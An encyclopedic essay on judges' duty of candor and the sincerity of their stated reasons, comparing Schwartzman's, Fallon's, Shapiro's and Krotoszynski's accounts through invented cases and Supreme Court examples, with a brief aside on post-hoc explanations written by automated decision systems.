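# The duty of judicial candor and the sincerity of stated reasons

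## What judicial candor means

Judicial candor is a judge's honesty and openness about the reasons for a decision. Judges in the United States and other common law countries explain many of their decisions in written opinions, and the conventional view is that a judge ought to believe what she writes. *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman 2008) defends that view but calls it "surprisingly controversial". Some judges and scholars hold that a judge may give reasons she does not believe, for example to keep a divided court together or to win obedience to an unpopular ruling. Others think a judge's private beliefs matter little as long as her stated reasons are good.

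Part of the disagreement about judicial candor comes from the term itself. The Harvard law professor Fallon, in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, notes that it appears in neither the US Constitution nor the statutory codes for judges and has no traditional legal meaning. He calls the concept largely an invention of lawyers and law professors, who use it in quite different ways. So it helps to settle what a judicial opinion is, and what a judge might be candid about, before asking what candor she owes to anyone.

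### Opinions and their readers

When a court decides a case, it announces a disposition, such as whether the plaintiff wins or a conviction stands, and explains its reasons in an opinion. Panels of three judges ordinarily hear US federal appeals, and the Supreme Court has nine Justices, so one judge usually drafts an opinion for the majority. The others can sign it, write a concurrence (which accepts the result and often gives different grounds for it), or dissent.

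Judges often decide matters without giving an opinion. A trial judge may just say "overruled." The Supreme Court almost never explains why it declines to hear a case, and, as Fallon notes, the federal courts of appeals resolve a growing number of cases without a written explanation. He therefore takes judicial candor to apply only where judges give reasons or have a legal duty to give them, and only to the issues they must analyse to resolve the case. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's public criticisms of Donald Trump during his first presidential campaign, for which she later apologized, were candid in the everyday sense but had nothing to do with judicial candor.

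The most immediate reader of an opinion is the party who lost. The winner already has what she wanted, but the loser must pay or go to prison and will want to know why. Schwartzman cites Ginsburg's experience from her earlier years on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court promised an immediate decision to any parties willing to go without an opinion, and in her nearly five years there, no litigant had accepted.

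Lower courts and future litigants read opinions to learn how the law applies to later cases. Common law systems rely on precedent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes as following an earlier decision in a later case because the two cases are the same. No two cases are the same in every detail, and the reasons in the earlier opinion do much to determine which details matter. Suppose a tenant falls on a broken stair, sues her landlord and wins. If the court's reason was that the lease promised repairs, the ruling gives little help to the next tenant, whose lease contains no such promise. If the reason was that every landlord must keep the stairs safe, the next tenant will probably win too. The first tenant would receive the same sum under either opinion, but the law for later tenants would differ. A judge's choice of reasons is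 therefore an exercise of power over people who were not part of the case.

Finally, published opinions let the public, including legislators and scholars, see how courts use the force of the state. Schwartzman bases his case for sincerity on the claim that people subject to that force must be able to examine the grounds for it.

### The lawyer's duty of candor

Lawyers more often encounter the phrase "duty of candor" in rules about their own conduct. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct, and its *Candor in Context* (2016) identifies the relevant one as Model Rule 3.3, "Candor Toward the Tribunal". Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, that state's version, prohibits a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court or offering evidence that she knows is false. It also requires her to disclose any directly adverse legal authority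 from the controlling jurisdiction that she knows of and her opponent has not mentioned.

None of this requires her to believe in her case. According to the official comments on the Kansas rule, a lawyer need not give a "disinterested exposition of the law", and the documents she files ordinarily present her client's assertions, not her own. She may argue for a reading of a statute that she thinks is the weaker one, provided she does not misstate what the statute says. The comments explain that she has this latitude because the court expects the other side to present the conflicting position. In an *ex parte* proceeding, where the other side is absent, she has less latitude and must tell the court every material fact she knows that bears on an informed decision, including those that hurt her case.

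An advocate who argues for a conclusion she doubts is doing her job, and everyone in the courtroom knows it. A judge writing an opinion is in a different position. She writes in her own voice or the court's, rather than passing on a client's assertions. Readers do not take the opinion for one side's argument, and unless a colleague writes separately, nobody presents the opposing argument. The dispute is over whether a judge may also argue for a conclusion she doubts, and the rule for lawyers does not settle it.

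### Sincerity and two senses of candor

Schwartzman proposes to break the vague idea of candor into two parts, sincerity and disclosure. His definition of sincerity, which he labels S1, comes to this:

> (S1) A person who says that *p* is sincere if and only if she means to say that *p* and believes that *p*.

A sincere speaker both means to say a thing and believes it. Someone who means to say it but does not believe it is insincere, while someone who did not mean to say it is neither sincere nor insincere, whatever she believes. Schwartzman's example is a person who thinks that Justice X is always right and Justice Y always wrong, but who mixes up the names in a heated argument and declares that X is always wrong. She has said something she does not believe, but she has misspoken rather than lied. A slip that happens to express what the speaker does believe is also neither sincere nor insincere.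 This third possibility hardly ever matters for judges, who revise their opinions through many drafts, but it matters a good deal for any speaker whose capacity to intend things is in doubt.

S1 does not require certainty, so a judge who finds a case close and decides it with misgivings can still state her conclusion sincerely. It does not require deep self-knowledge either. Schwartzman adds that, strictly, sincerity depends on what the speaker *thinks* she believes, so a person who is wrong about her own mind is mistaken, not insincere.

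A speaker can be sincere in this sense and still conceal a good deal, as an old story about St Athanasius shows. He was rowing on a river when his persecutors, rowing the other way, asked him where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he answered, and rowed past them. He deceived them, but he satisfies S1 because he said something true, believed it and meant to say it.

What Athanasius lacked was candor, and here Schwartzman finds that writers on judges have meant two different things by the word:

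> (C1) A judge is candid if and only if she discloses enough to avoid knowingly misleading others about the decision.
>
> (C2) A judge is candid if and only if she discloses everything she believes is relevant to the decision.

C1, candor as not misleading, follows the law professor David Shapiro, who published a well-known defence of judicial candor in 1987. C2, candor as full disclosure, follows Scott Idleman, a critic of strong duties of candor. Shapiro did not keep the two entirely separate. Fallon observes that Shapiro's formal definition concerns only false or misleading statements, but that he also praises certain judges for admitting how hard their cases were and how strong the opposing arguments were, which is much more than his definition requires.

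Athanasius fails both tests. To separate the two tests, Schwartzman describes a court of appeals with three judges, J, K and L, who agree on who should win but disagree about why. J believes that two grounds, R1 and R2, each independently justify the result. He would rather rely on R1 because it extends the law in a direction he likes. K and L prefer R2 and reject R1 as legally incorrect. J, who is writing for the court, bases a unanimous opinion on R2 and leaves R1 out, to save time or perhaps to keep good relations with his colleagues.

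In the tenant's case, R2 is the promise of repairs in the lease, and R1 is a general duty on all landlords to keep stairs safe. J believes that the lease settles the matter, so his opinion is sincere under S1. On Schwartzman's reading, it also passes C1, because the three judges did agree on the lease as the ground, and nobody who reads the opinion will be wrong about the basis of the court's judgment. It fails C2 because J leaves out the general duty, which he thinks is relevant and finds the most compelling ground. A lawyer for the next tenant would want to know that one of the three judges already accepts that duty.

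Schwartzman does not think J has done anything wrong, and he doubts that ordinary intuitions about the word "candor" can show which definition is right. He would rather ask two questions about judges' duties that a definition cannot answer: what judges must disclose, and whether they must be sincere in what they do disclose.

### Subjective and objective standards

S1, C1 and C2 all depend on the judge's state of mind, including what she believes, what she intends, and whether she *knowingly* misleads. Fallon calls such conceptions subjective. An objective conception measures the opinion against an outside standard, such as what a reasonable and informed lawyer would need to be told, regardless of what the judge believed or intended.

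He illustrates the difference with an imaginary opinion that reads, in full, "Plaintiff wins because *Marbury v. Madison* so dictates". (In *Marbury*, decided in 1803, the Supreme Court established its power to strike down legislation.) Suppose the judge believes that *Marbury* controls, but informed lawyers would find it debatable whether the case has any bearing on the dispute. She meets a subjective standard of honesty that requires only avoiding falsehood, but she fails an objective standard of reasonable disclosure because a competent reader cannot see how she got from *Marbury* to the result.

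A fully objective standard would count every serious error of law or logic as a lapse of candor. Fallon finds no prominent commentator who endorses that standard, understandably, since bad reasoning can be criticized as such. He takes more seriously a limited version on which candor includes asking uncomfortable questions. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld racially segregated railway cars and accepted that the law implied no stigma. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), it dismissed the suggestion that prejudice lay behind the exclusion of people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. The Justices in those majorities may have believed everything in the opinions they joined. If those opinions nonetheless lacked candor, it was because the Justices were unwilling to ask uncomfortable questions, a failure that S1 does not cover.

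Outsiders can apply a subjective standard even though they cannot look inside a judge's head. Fallon argues that a judge's candor depends by definition on her mental state, but that this is a separate matter from how to prove it. Criminal courts routinely infer a defendant's intent from public facts. Outsiders can assess a judge's sincerity in the same way, though they have less to go on, since nobody cross-examines a judge about her opinions.

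### Sufficient and operative reasons

The word "reason" is also ambiguous. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) explains, philosophers of action commonly begin by separating normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. The distinction also applies to judges. A sufficient reason would justify the decision by itself, whether or not it influenced the judge, while an operative reason is one that in fact produced the decision. On Schwartzman's account, judges should give sufficient reasons. These need not be the best available, and a decision may have several.

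Judge J's opinion shows how the reason that justifies a result can differ from the reason that led the judge to it. The lease is a sufficient reason for the tenant to win, and J believes that it is. But J may have sided with the tenant because he thought all landlords should keep their stairs safe, and noticed the clause in the lease only afterwards. His opinion would still be sincere, because he asserts only that the lease justifies the result, and he believes it does.

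A harsher case is Schwartzman's imagined judge who decides by the rule "criminal defendants always lose", which comes from a discussion of whether judges could make their principles public. Suppose she presides over a trial with overwhelming evidence of guilt. She convicts, cites the evidence, and believes it is enough to convict, but she would have convicted without it. If her opinion claims only that the evidence justifies the verdict, she satisfies S1. Whether she satisfies C1 depends on what readers take an opinion to be. She misleads nobody if they take it as a statement of the grounds that support the judgment, but she knowingly and badly misleads them if they take it as a report of how she came to decide. Much of the dispute over judicial candor is about which of these an opinion is supposed to be.

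The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s held that judges often reach a result first and look for legal reasons afterwards. In *One Judges Views*, Posner (2023), a longtime federal appeals judge, agrees at least that judges tend not to be candid about how they decide. He says they try to deflect criticism by claiming merely to apply the law.

### Verdicts and explanations from separate processes

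A human judge's actual reason and her written reason at least belong to one mind. In an automated system, separate programs may produce the decision and the stated reasons. Suppose a public agency uses software to rule on benefits claims. One program reads a claimant's file and refuses the claim. A language model then receives the file and the verdict and writes a page of reasons, citing savings above the legal limit. If the savings do exceed the limit, the page contains a sufficient reason for the refusal. But the first program may have responded to something else in the file, such as the claimant's address, and the language model had no access to its workings. AI researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what actually produced the output. They call an explanation "post-hoc" if it comes after the decision, whether from the same process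 or from another.

Courts have a mild form of this arrangement, since law clerks draft many of the opinions that judges sign. But the judge can read the draft and ask herself whether she believes it and whether it has anything to do with why she voted as she did. No component of the agency's system can do both. S1 also presupposes a speaker who has beliefs and means what she says, and it is unclear whether either program is one. The page of reasons may then be neither sincere nor insincere, like the slip of the tongue about Justice X, and the claimant who reads it still does not know why the program turned her down.

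## The argument that judges must believe the reasons they give

In his 1987 defence of judicial candor, David Shapiro asked who would be "Grinch-like enough to argue for lack of candor", and Fallon, who quotes the line, answers that almost nobody would. It is harder to explain why a judge must believe the reasons she gives, since a sound argument is sound whoever makes it. Shapiro's answer relied mostly on the effects that judges' dissembling has on courts and the law. Two decades later, Schwartzman wanted an answer that did not rest mainly on such effects, so he based his on what judges owe to the people they rule on.

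### Restraint and trust

Shapiro's argument starts from the limits on a judge's power. A statute or precedent restrains a judge only if other people can check her decision against it, which they do by reading her reasons. Krotoszynski (2022), in *On the Importance of Being Earnest*, quotes Shapiro's warning that such limits "count for little if judges feel free to believe one thing about them" and say another. A judge who privately thinks that a statute forbids a result can evade the statute by writing a plausible opinion that says it allows the result, and few readers will notice if she writes well.

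Shapiro's other main concern was trust. Drawing heavily on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*, he argued that people have a general interest in not being lied to, and that this interest is stronger when the speaker can use the force of the state against them. He also wrote that a lack of candor "seldom goes undetected for long" and that its discovery makes people more cynical about judges. The claim about detection is hard to test, because nobody can count the lapses that went undetected.

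One objection to arguments of this kind is that a single insincere opinion would sometimes do more good than harm. Shapiro answered, somewhat as a concession, that he was perhaps arguing for "nothing more than a species of rule-utilitarianism". A rule-utilitarian assesses an act by whether it follows a rule that would have good results if people generally kept to it, rather than by the results of the act itself. A judge who writes an insincere opinion can usually see its benefit at once, but the damage to public trust builds up over many opinions by many judges, and none of them sees much of it. A judge who weighs each case separately will therefore tend to underestimate the damage, and she does better to follow the rule. Shapiro allowed for exceptions but expected them to be extremely rare in any society that aims to be just.

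Schwartzman's first objection to this kind of defence is that it depends on facts nobody has established. Other writers have added that candor gives lower courts better guidance and strengthens public support for the judiciary, but critics of candor predict the opposite with equal confidence, and he regards both sets of claims as speculative. His more serious objection is that the defence gives the wrong kind of explanation. People ordinarily think of truthfulness as a limit on how they may pursue good results, and would not abandon it if untruthfulness produced better ones. A man who learns that the judge did not believe the reasons she gave for ruling against him will feel that she has wronged him, and is unlikely to be thinking about public confidence in the courts.

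### Force needs a reason

Schwartzman's own argument starts from the force behind court orders. A person who defies a judgment can lose her property or her freedom, and he holds that anyone who uses such force must be able to justify it. His first principle, the principle of legal justification, comes to this:

> (LJ) A judge's decision is legitimate only if she has a sufficient reason for it.

He deliberately makes LJ a minimal requirement that excludes only arbitrary decisions. If a duty of sincerity depended on one theory of how judges should decide cases, everyone who rejected the theory could reject the duty. LJ doesn't specify what counts as a good reason, so textualists, who go by the words of the statute, and pragmatists, who look to consequences, can both accept it. The reason doesn't have to be a legal one, since some theories let judges look beyond the law when it doesn't settle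 a case. LJ also doesn't require the judge to tell anyone her reason.

Three arguments support requiring judges to give reasons for their decisions. People who bring a dispute to court offer the judge arguments and expect her to weigh them. If they had wanted an arbitrary answer, they could have drawn lots. People whom the state or an opponent forces into court have a stronger claim to a reason, because they never agreed to the procedure, and Schwartzman thinks that imposing a decision on them without one is "a form of oppression". He gives most weight to a liberal idea of political legitimacy, on which officials may exercise power only for reasons that the people subject to it can, in principle, understand and accept. Those reasons must be able to persuade a reasonable person in the losing party's position, even if they do not persuade the losing party herself.

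An invented case shows what LJ requires and what each later principle adds. A city revokes a food truck owner's licence after an inspector finds a broken refrigerator in the truck. The city's code allows this for a "serious" violation but does not define the word. The owner challenges the decision in court 33 days after the date on the city's letter, and the law bars any challenge made more than 30 days after that date. The judge rules for the city. The missed deadline is a sufficient reason for that ruling, but the broken refrigerator is at best a debatable one.

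If the judge reached her ruling by tossing a coin, she violated LJ, even if the result was right or the file contained a good reason for it, because she never considered that reason. If instead she read the file, saw that the challenge was late and ruled for the city on that ground, she satisfied LJ, even if her whole order reads "Challenge dismissed."

### Making the reason public

The one-line order leaves the owner guessing. She may have lost because of the calendar or because of the refrigerator, and her lawyer does not know what to attack on appeal. Schwartzman's second principle, public legal justification, deals with this:

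> (PLJ) A judge's decision is legitimate only if she (i) has a sufficient reason for it and (ii) makes that reason known to the people it governs.

The judge who wrote "Challenge dismissed" passes LJ and fails PLJ. To satisfy PLJ, she must add that the owner filed three days late.

PLJ requires a judge to actually publish the reason. Immanuel Kant had proposed a hypothetical test, under which an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. Schwartzman doubts that anyone can apply this test in hard cases, since it means guessing how much opposition an imaginary audience would raise. Actual publication removes the need to guess. He also asks for only a weak form of publicity, in which the court makes the opinion available to anyone who cares to read it.

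His first argument for PLJ is about respect. A judge can give only the reasons that seem sufficient to her, and she cannot check from outside her own point of view whether they are. When she publishes them, she treats the people she rules on as capable of following an argument and gives them a chance to find any mistakes. If the owner's lawyer knows that the judge decided the case on the deadline, he can check the calendar and the statute.

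The second argument is that public scrutiny improves judges' reasoning. Schwartzman expects a judge who anticipates criticism to take more care, and he cites the law professors William Richman and William Reynolds, who called unpublished opinions "dreadful in quality" and blamed the lack of accountability. Critics can also catch plain errors and prejudice. Judges know little about most cases beyond what the parties tell them, so published reasons may prompt someone who knows more to come forward. Lawyers can use the criticisms on appeal or in later cases, much as they use old dissents.

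Read literally, PLJ would make every one-word ruling on an objection, and every appeal decided without an opinion, illegitimate unless the reason was already plain to the people concerned. It often is plain when a lawyer has just stated the ground of her objection, and a defender of PLJ could say that the context supplies the reason in such cases. But context does not supply the reason when an appeals court affirms a long and contested judgment without comment.

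### From a good reason to a believed one

In a talk about his paper, Schwartzman presents it as a puzzle that a judge can satisfy PLJ and still be insincere. PLJ looks at first like a principle of sincerity, since a judge who publishes the reason she has will normally believe it.

Suppose the judge in the food-truck case is mistaken about the law. She thinks that the 30 days run from the day the letter arrived, five days after its date, so that the owner filed on day 28 and was in time. She also thinks that a broken refrigerator is a serious violation and that the city should win for that reason. But a ruling on what "serious" means would be long and controversial, so she writes that the owner missed the deadline, which she believes to be false. As it happens, it is true. The owner did miss the deadline, that is a sufficient reason for her to lose, and the opinion states it. If a judge can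 be said to have a reason without believing that it is sufficient, the opinion passes PLJ. It fails the next principle, the principle of judicial sincerity:

> (PJS) A judge's decision is legitimate only if she (i) believes that a reason is sufficient to justify it and (ii) makes that reason known to the people the decision governs.

A judge can also satisfy PJS and fail LJ. Suppose the legislature had extended the deadline to 60 days the year before, and neither the judge nor the lawyers noticed. If she sincerely writes that the challenge came too late, she still has not justified her decision. Schwartzman has therefore replaced "has a sufficient reason" with "believes that she has one", rather than adding a condition to PLJ, and the replacement needs its own argument. The philosopher Martin Golding, for example, held that whether a decision is justifiable depends on how well the judge reasoned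 it, regardless of what she believed.

Schwartzman gives two arguments for the change. The first is that a judge is more likely to give sufficient reasons if she gives ones she believes are sufficient. He calls the duty of sincerity a "subjective correlative" of the duty to justify. A judge can only try to give reasons that are in fact sufficient by giving the ones that seem sufficient to her.

This support can be strong. Suppose half the arguments lawyers put to a judge are sufficient, and she assesses any given argument correctly four times out of five. An argument she believes then has an 80 percent chance of being sufficient, compared with 20 percent for one she rejects, so if she publishes arguments she rejects, they will usually be insufficient.

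The first support holds only when other things are equal, as Schwartzman says, and they may not be on a panel of judges. Suppose a judge rejects an argument that two colleagues believe, and each colleague is as reliable as she is and judges independently. On the same assumptions, the argument again has an 80 percent chance of being sufficient, so she would not be giving the public a worse reason by joining their opinion against her own view. She might take their agreement as evidence, change her mind and join sincerely. If she does not change her mind, the first support gives her no ground for refusing to sign.

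The argument faces a further difficulty even when a judge sits alone, because its first support is about what usually happens. In the food-truck case the disbelieved reason was a good one, so the owner received exactly what she is owed under LJ and PLJ. If her only complaint is that judges who behave this way *usually* give bad reasons, the argument comes close to Shapiro's, which justifies a rule by its results over many cases. Schwartzman does not entirely deny this. He describes his argument as having one part about the rights of the people affected and another about how best to satisfy them, and he counts the second as consequentialist. The rights distinguish his view from Shapiro's, but the step that introduces belief depends heavily on the claim about results.

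His second argument is that the public cannot scrutinize the reasons a judge thinks sufficient if she does not state them. The owner's lawyer will spend the appeal arguing about the deadline, and nobody will examine the judge's actual reason for taking away someone's livelihood, which is that she thinks a broken refrigerator is a serious violation. She may act on that view again and cite another convenient deadline.

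Some benefits of publicity, however, do not depend on whether the judge believes her stated reasons. A judge who fears criticism may refine an argument she rejects as carefully as one she accepts, or even more carefully. Readers can find errors in it, and lawyers can improve on it in later cases. Insincerity prevents only criticism of the judge's own view of what justifies the result. That loss matters most when the judge, or a court that follows her, will face the same question again, and less in an unusual case where the stated reason is sound and the hidden one will never come up again.

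Fallon suggests a more direct way to get from a duty to give good reasons to a duty to believe them. He argues that citizens of a democracy see themselves as partners in governing and judges as their servants, and that an official who lies to them treats them as subjects. On this view, the food-truck owner has a complaint even though the deadline had passed. The judge believed she was on time but told her, in the official document that took away her licence, that the court considered her late. She can make that complaint without showing that the reason was bad or that public debate suffered. Fallon therefore thinks any plausible account of judicial candor must ban lies and deliberate attempts to mislead, though he leaves open whether extreme cases might justify an exception.

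His argument and Schwartzman's fit together fairly well. The claim that people subject to force deserve reasons explains why a judge must give reasons at all, and the wrong of lying explains why she must believe them. The combination works only if a judge who gives a reason also tells her readers that she accepts it. If everyone read opinions the way they read a lawyer's brief, as the best available case for a result, a judge who gave reasons she didn't believe would not be lying.

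### Only reasons she believes

PJS still permits a good deal of insincerity. It requires one believed reason and puts no limit on what else the judge may write. Suppose she believes, correctly, that the challenge was late and that this settles the case. She also thinks the refrigerator was a trivial matter. Worried that readers will find it harsh to take away a licence over three days, she adds two pages on the danger of spoiled food and concludes that the violation was serious enough to justify the ruling by itself. She has stated one reason that she believes sufficient, so she passes PJS. But most readers will come away thinking that she found the truck dangerous. Schwartzman adds a clause to exclude this:

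> (PJS′) A judge's decision is legitimate only if she satisfies PJS and also (iii) publicly gives only reasons for it that she believes are sufficient.

The two pages fail PJS′. The judge may still report that the city relied on the refrigerator, explain why she does not need to decide the point, or say that she found the argument weak, but she may not offer it as her own ground. Read strictly, clause (iii) would also prevent a judge from citing several considerations that justify a result only in combination. On the sensible reading, the combination counts as a single reason.

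Schwartzman does not extend the duty beyond PJS′. Judge J satisfies it in the tenant's case, where he relied on the lease and left out the ground he preferred.

### What moved the judge

PJS′, like the definition of sincerity, places no condition on what caused the decision. Suppose the food truck parks under the judge's window and she is sick of the smell of onions. She wanted the city to win before she opened the file, so she looked for a ground and found the deadline. She correctly believes that the deadline settles the case. She therefore satisfies Schwartzman's principle, even though her operative reason was her dislike of the smell.

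Schwartzman applies the principle of sincerity to a real episode in much the same way. In 1978, while the Supreme Court was working on *Bakke*, its first major decision on affirmative action in university admissions, Justice Harry Blackmun wrote the majority opinion in a tax case, *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States*. According to John Jeffries's biography of Justice Lewis Powell, Powell said privately that he would have fired a law-firm associate who produced such work. He joined the opinion anyway and told a clerk, "we don't want to upset Harry in Bakke." Powell agreed with the outcome. Schwartzman says that Powell violated the principle by joining if he rejected Blackmun's reasoning, but complied with it if he thought the reasoning sufficient and would only have preferred another ground. Powell's wish to keep Blackmun happy does not affect whether he complied.

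People made a similar charge against Chief Justice John Roberts after he voted in 2012 to uphold the central provision of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Some accounts held that he acted out of concern for the Court's legacy and his own, whatever the law required. Hageman asks in *Judicial candor and extralegal reasoning* whether a judge moved by such concerns must disclose them, and answers in the subtitle that extralegal reasons require "legal justifications (and no more)". Even if the accounts are right about Roberts's motives, his compliance with PJS′ depends only on whether he believed that the legal argument in his opinion was enough, and the motives alone do not settle that.

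Other defenders of candor ask for more. Shapiro said that judges' stated reasons should not be "mere pretexts" or conflict with any further motive they are conscious of. He did not want judges to search for the deepest explanation of their own conduct, and he thought it unreasonable to press them for one. The judge who was sick of the onions knew she was looking for an excuse, so she probably fails Shapiro's test. *Remarks of Gillian E. Metzger* likewise takes candor to concern "what's really driving a judicial decision".

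Whether the scrutiny argument supports PJS′ depends on what Schwartzman means by the "actual grounds" of a judgment, which he says insincerity keeps from public debate. If he means the considerations that the judge thinks justify the result, the argument supports PJS′. If he means the considerations that produced the result, PJS′ is too weak, because it lets the judge hide her dislike of the smell of onions. His concern with justification favours the first reading. The owner needs to know whether the state was entitled to take her licence, which depends on the deadline and not on what the judge dislikes. This reading is less satisfactory where the law leaves the outcome open. If the statute let the judge excuse a short delay, she might have had a sufficient reason for either decision. Her dislike of the truck would then have determined who won, and an opinion could satisfy PJS′ without revealing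 this.

### Krotoszynski on makeweights

Lawyers call an argument a makeweight when someone adds it to make a case look stronger. Krotoszynski's "constitutional makeweights" are whole doctrines that the Supreme Court recites as the basis of its decisions although, in his view, they do little to determine them.

Krotoszynski's main example is *stare decisis*, the rule of following precedent, in the Supreme Court's constitutional cases. The Court has listed more than half a dozen factors that are supposed to govern when it overrules a precedent. He finds that they hardly constrain it, and notes that by 2019 it had overruled at least 232 of its decisions. He especially criticizes *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). The lead opinion warned that overruling *Roe v. Wade* under political pressure would damage the Court's legitimacy, but then discarded the framework that *Roe* had set up for judging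 abortion laws. The Court overruled both cases in 2022.

Krotoszynski makes the same charge against *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court said it deferred because Congress had implicitly given agencies the power to fill gaps. He thinks the Justices were really asking whether the agency knew the subject better than they did. His third example is affirmative action in university admissions, where the Court claimed to apply "strict scrutiny", its most demanding test, but in his view applied a looser one. He was describing the law as of 2022. The Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023 and overruled *Chevron* in 2024.

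For contrast, he points to doctrines that predict results, such as the rule that courts will almost never bar a newspaper in advance from publishing information it holds. Comparing the rule judges state with the pattern of their decisions lets him look for insincerity without knowing their private thoughts. The comparison is useful evidence, but it does not prove that any particular judge is insincere. A Justice may sincerely believe in a vague test and apply it unevenly. The Court also has nine members, who change over time, so its decisions can be inconsistent even if each Justice believed every opinion she signed.

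Krotoszynski's case against makeweights is mostly prudential, like Shapiro's. Federal judges are unelected and command neither an army nor a budget, so he argues that people obey them only because their reasons persuade. A doctrine that does not decide cases also leaves lawyers unsure whether to argue the official rule or the one they suspect judges use. And a judge who gives an insincere reason may be committed to it in a later case where she dislikes the result. Krotoszynski misreads Schwartzman as a defender of strategic insincerity who eventually "pulls his punch", when Schwartzman sets out the critics' arguments in order to answer them.

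The practical point about lawyers is convincing, because anyone advising a client needs to know which rule the court will apply. The evidence about public trust is weaker. Krotoszynski says that people accept unwelcome judgments more readily when judges give their real reasons, and cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler. But Tyler's finding was about whether people think the procedure was fair, not whether the judge believed her opinion. Krotoszynski also credits the public's confidence in federal courts to their generally sincere reasons, and cites a 2017 Gallup poll in which 68 percent of Americans trusted the judicial branch, in line with the average since 1972. But he also says that the Court has long relied on makeweights. If trust stayed near its average throughout, the poll does not show that makeweights erode it.

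His remedy is for the Court to describe its doctrines as they are, even if the honest version is much vaguer. *Stare decisis* in constitutional cases might turn out to be only a duty to consider a precedent and explain any departure from it. He also wants judges to give "the actual legal, policy, and factual considerations that led them" to a result. This demand for operative reasons goes further than PJS′. The judge who ruled against the food truck because of the onions could satisfy Schwartzman by citing the deadline, but not Krotoszynski, because the deadline did not lead her to rule for the city.

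## How much of their thinking judges must disclose

Krotoszynski wants judges to publish the considerations that led them to a result, while Schwartzman requires only a sufficient reason that they believe. Fallon accommodates both demands by treating them as different kinds of standard. His 2017 essay distinguishes an obligation of candor, which is seriously wrong for a judge to breach, from an ideal of candor, which even very good judges often fail to meet. He once thought that Justices who kept quiet about their moral or political motives had breached the obligation, but he now thinks that most of them have only fallen short of the ideal.

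### Fallon's minimum

The obligation has three parts:

> (1) A judge writing for herself makes only arguments she believes are valid. She writes or joins a majority opinion only if it contains arguments she believes can support the result. (2) She does not deliberately mislead her readers, or write what she knows is likely to mislead them. (3) She tries conscientiously to show a reasonable reader who knows the law how she could think her reasons legally adequate.

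The duty to believe is close to PJS′, but less strict for a judge who signs a colleague's opinion. She may sign an opinion with arguments she thinks are weak or even fallacious if it also contains enough that she accepts.

Whether a judge misleads depends partly on what her readers expect. Suppose she writes that the court leaves a question open, though she has privately made up her mind. A friend who claimed to be undecided while 99 percent sure would mislead us. But lawyers know that courts try not to decide more than a case requires, so Fallon finds nothing misleading in her statement. He says the same of *United States v. Windsor* (2013), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal refusal to recognize same-sex marriages and left open whether states had to permit them. Justice Antonin Scalia protested that the majority's language effectively settled that question too. Fallon replies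 that a Justice who had tentatively decided the question could still have changed her mind before a case raised it.

The duty to be intelligible combines a subjective test with an objective one. The judge must try to make her reasoning clear to a reasonable reader, but she does not have to succeed. Fallon applies this to his one-line opinion, "Plaintiff wins because *Marbury v. Madison* so dictates". That line might be enough in some cases. But if neither side thought *Marbury* worth citing, the judge should know that the line will baffle her readers, and she cannot claim to have made an honest effort. Even where the line meets the minimum, it falls short of the ideal if lawyers could reasonably dispute *Marbury*'s relevance.

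His real example is *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co.* (1989), which asked whether Congress, when it regulates commerce, can take away the states' immunity from suits in federal court. Four Justices said yes and explained why at length. Justice Byron White cast the deciding fifth vote. He spent most of his opinion arguing that Congress had not meant to remove that immunity in the statute at issue, but accepted that a majority disagreed with him. He then dealt with the constitutional question in one sentence, writing that he agreed with Justice William Brennan's conclusion, "although I do not agree with much of his reasoning".

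Nothing suggests that White was insincere. He presumably believed that Congress had the power, and he was open about his disagreement with Brennan. But he published no reason of his own, so he fails both Schwartzman's requirement of publicity and Fallon's duty to be intelligible. Five Justices agreed that the power existed but not on why, so a lawyer with a slightly different statute could not tell how far the power extended. The Court overruled the decision seven years later.

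### When the law leaves a choice

Fallon has more trouble with a Justice who gives a clear reason of a kind that she accepts in some cases and ignores in others. In *Clinton v. New York* (1998), Justice John Paul Stevens relied on the Constitution's text and the debates behind it to strike down a law that let the president cancel parts of bills he had signed. In other cases he followed precedents without answering colleagues who objected that those precedents departed from the original meaning. Scalia professed to follow text and original meaning, but in *Printz v. United States* (1997) he acknowledged that no constitutional text addressed the precise question and struck down a federal statute on other grounds. A reader can understand each opinion and still not know why that kind of argument prevailed in that case.

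Fallon "reluctantly" concludes that such opinions need not breach the obligation. The constitutional scholar Philip Bobbitt holds that lawyers have six accepted kinds of constitutional argument (historical, textual, structural, doctrinal, ethical and prudential) and that a judge may rely on any of them without defending the choice. Fallon disagrees, but a judge who shares Bobbitt's view can sincerely think she has explained enough. Fallon also hesitates to bring a serious charge over something Justices may do all the time. A common practice can still do harm, but he wants to reserve the charge for conduct to which no decent judge would sink, which excludes unexplained choices of method.

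His rule for moral and policy considerations likewise depends on the judge's own understanding of the law. If she believes her stated reasons would be legally inadequate without such a consideration, she must disclose it. Otherwise, readers will wrongly assume she thought the stated reasons were enough.

Suppose the statute in the food-truck case lets a judge excuse a short delay. One judge thinks the law leaves the choice entirely to her, and she refuses because leniency would encourage late challenges. She must disclose that reason. Another judge refuses out of the same worry, but he reads the statute as making the deadline a sufficient ground for refusal in any ordinary case, so he may cite the deadline alone. The owner loses either way, but only the first judge's opinion gives the owner a policy argument to attack. This difference is awkward because the two judges had the same motive,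 but it is hard to avoid if the duty depends on what each judge believes is sufficient to justify the decision.

Fallon limits the duty of candor to a judge's reasons and excludes the psychological factors that may have inclined the judge to accept them. A judge who was sick of the smell of onions, for example, would not have to mention it. Like Shapiro, Fallon would not press judges for ever deeper explanations, and he adds that judges are often unaware of what influences them.

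### The ideal

An ideally candid judge would set out every step from her legal premises to her conclusion, including any moral or policy judgment that played a part. She would also ask hard questions about the facts and arguments before her, which the majority in *Plessy* failed to do. Fallon sees no need for her to disclose a passing thought that she put aside, such as that one of the lawyers was obnoxious. This exemption does not cover the judge in the food-truck case, because the smell did influence her.

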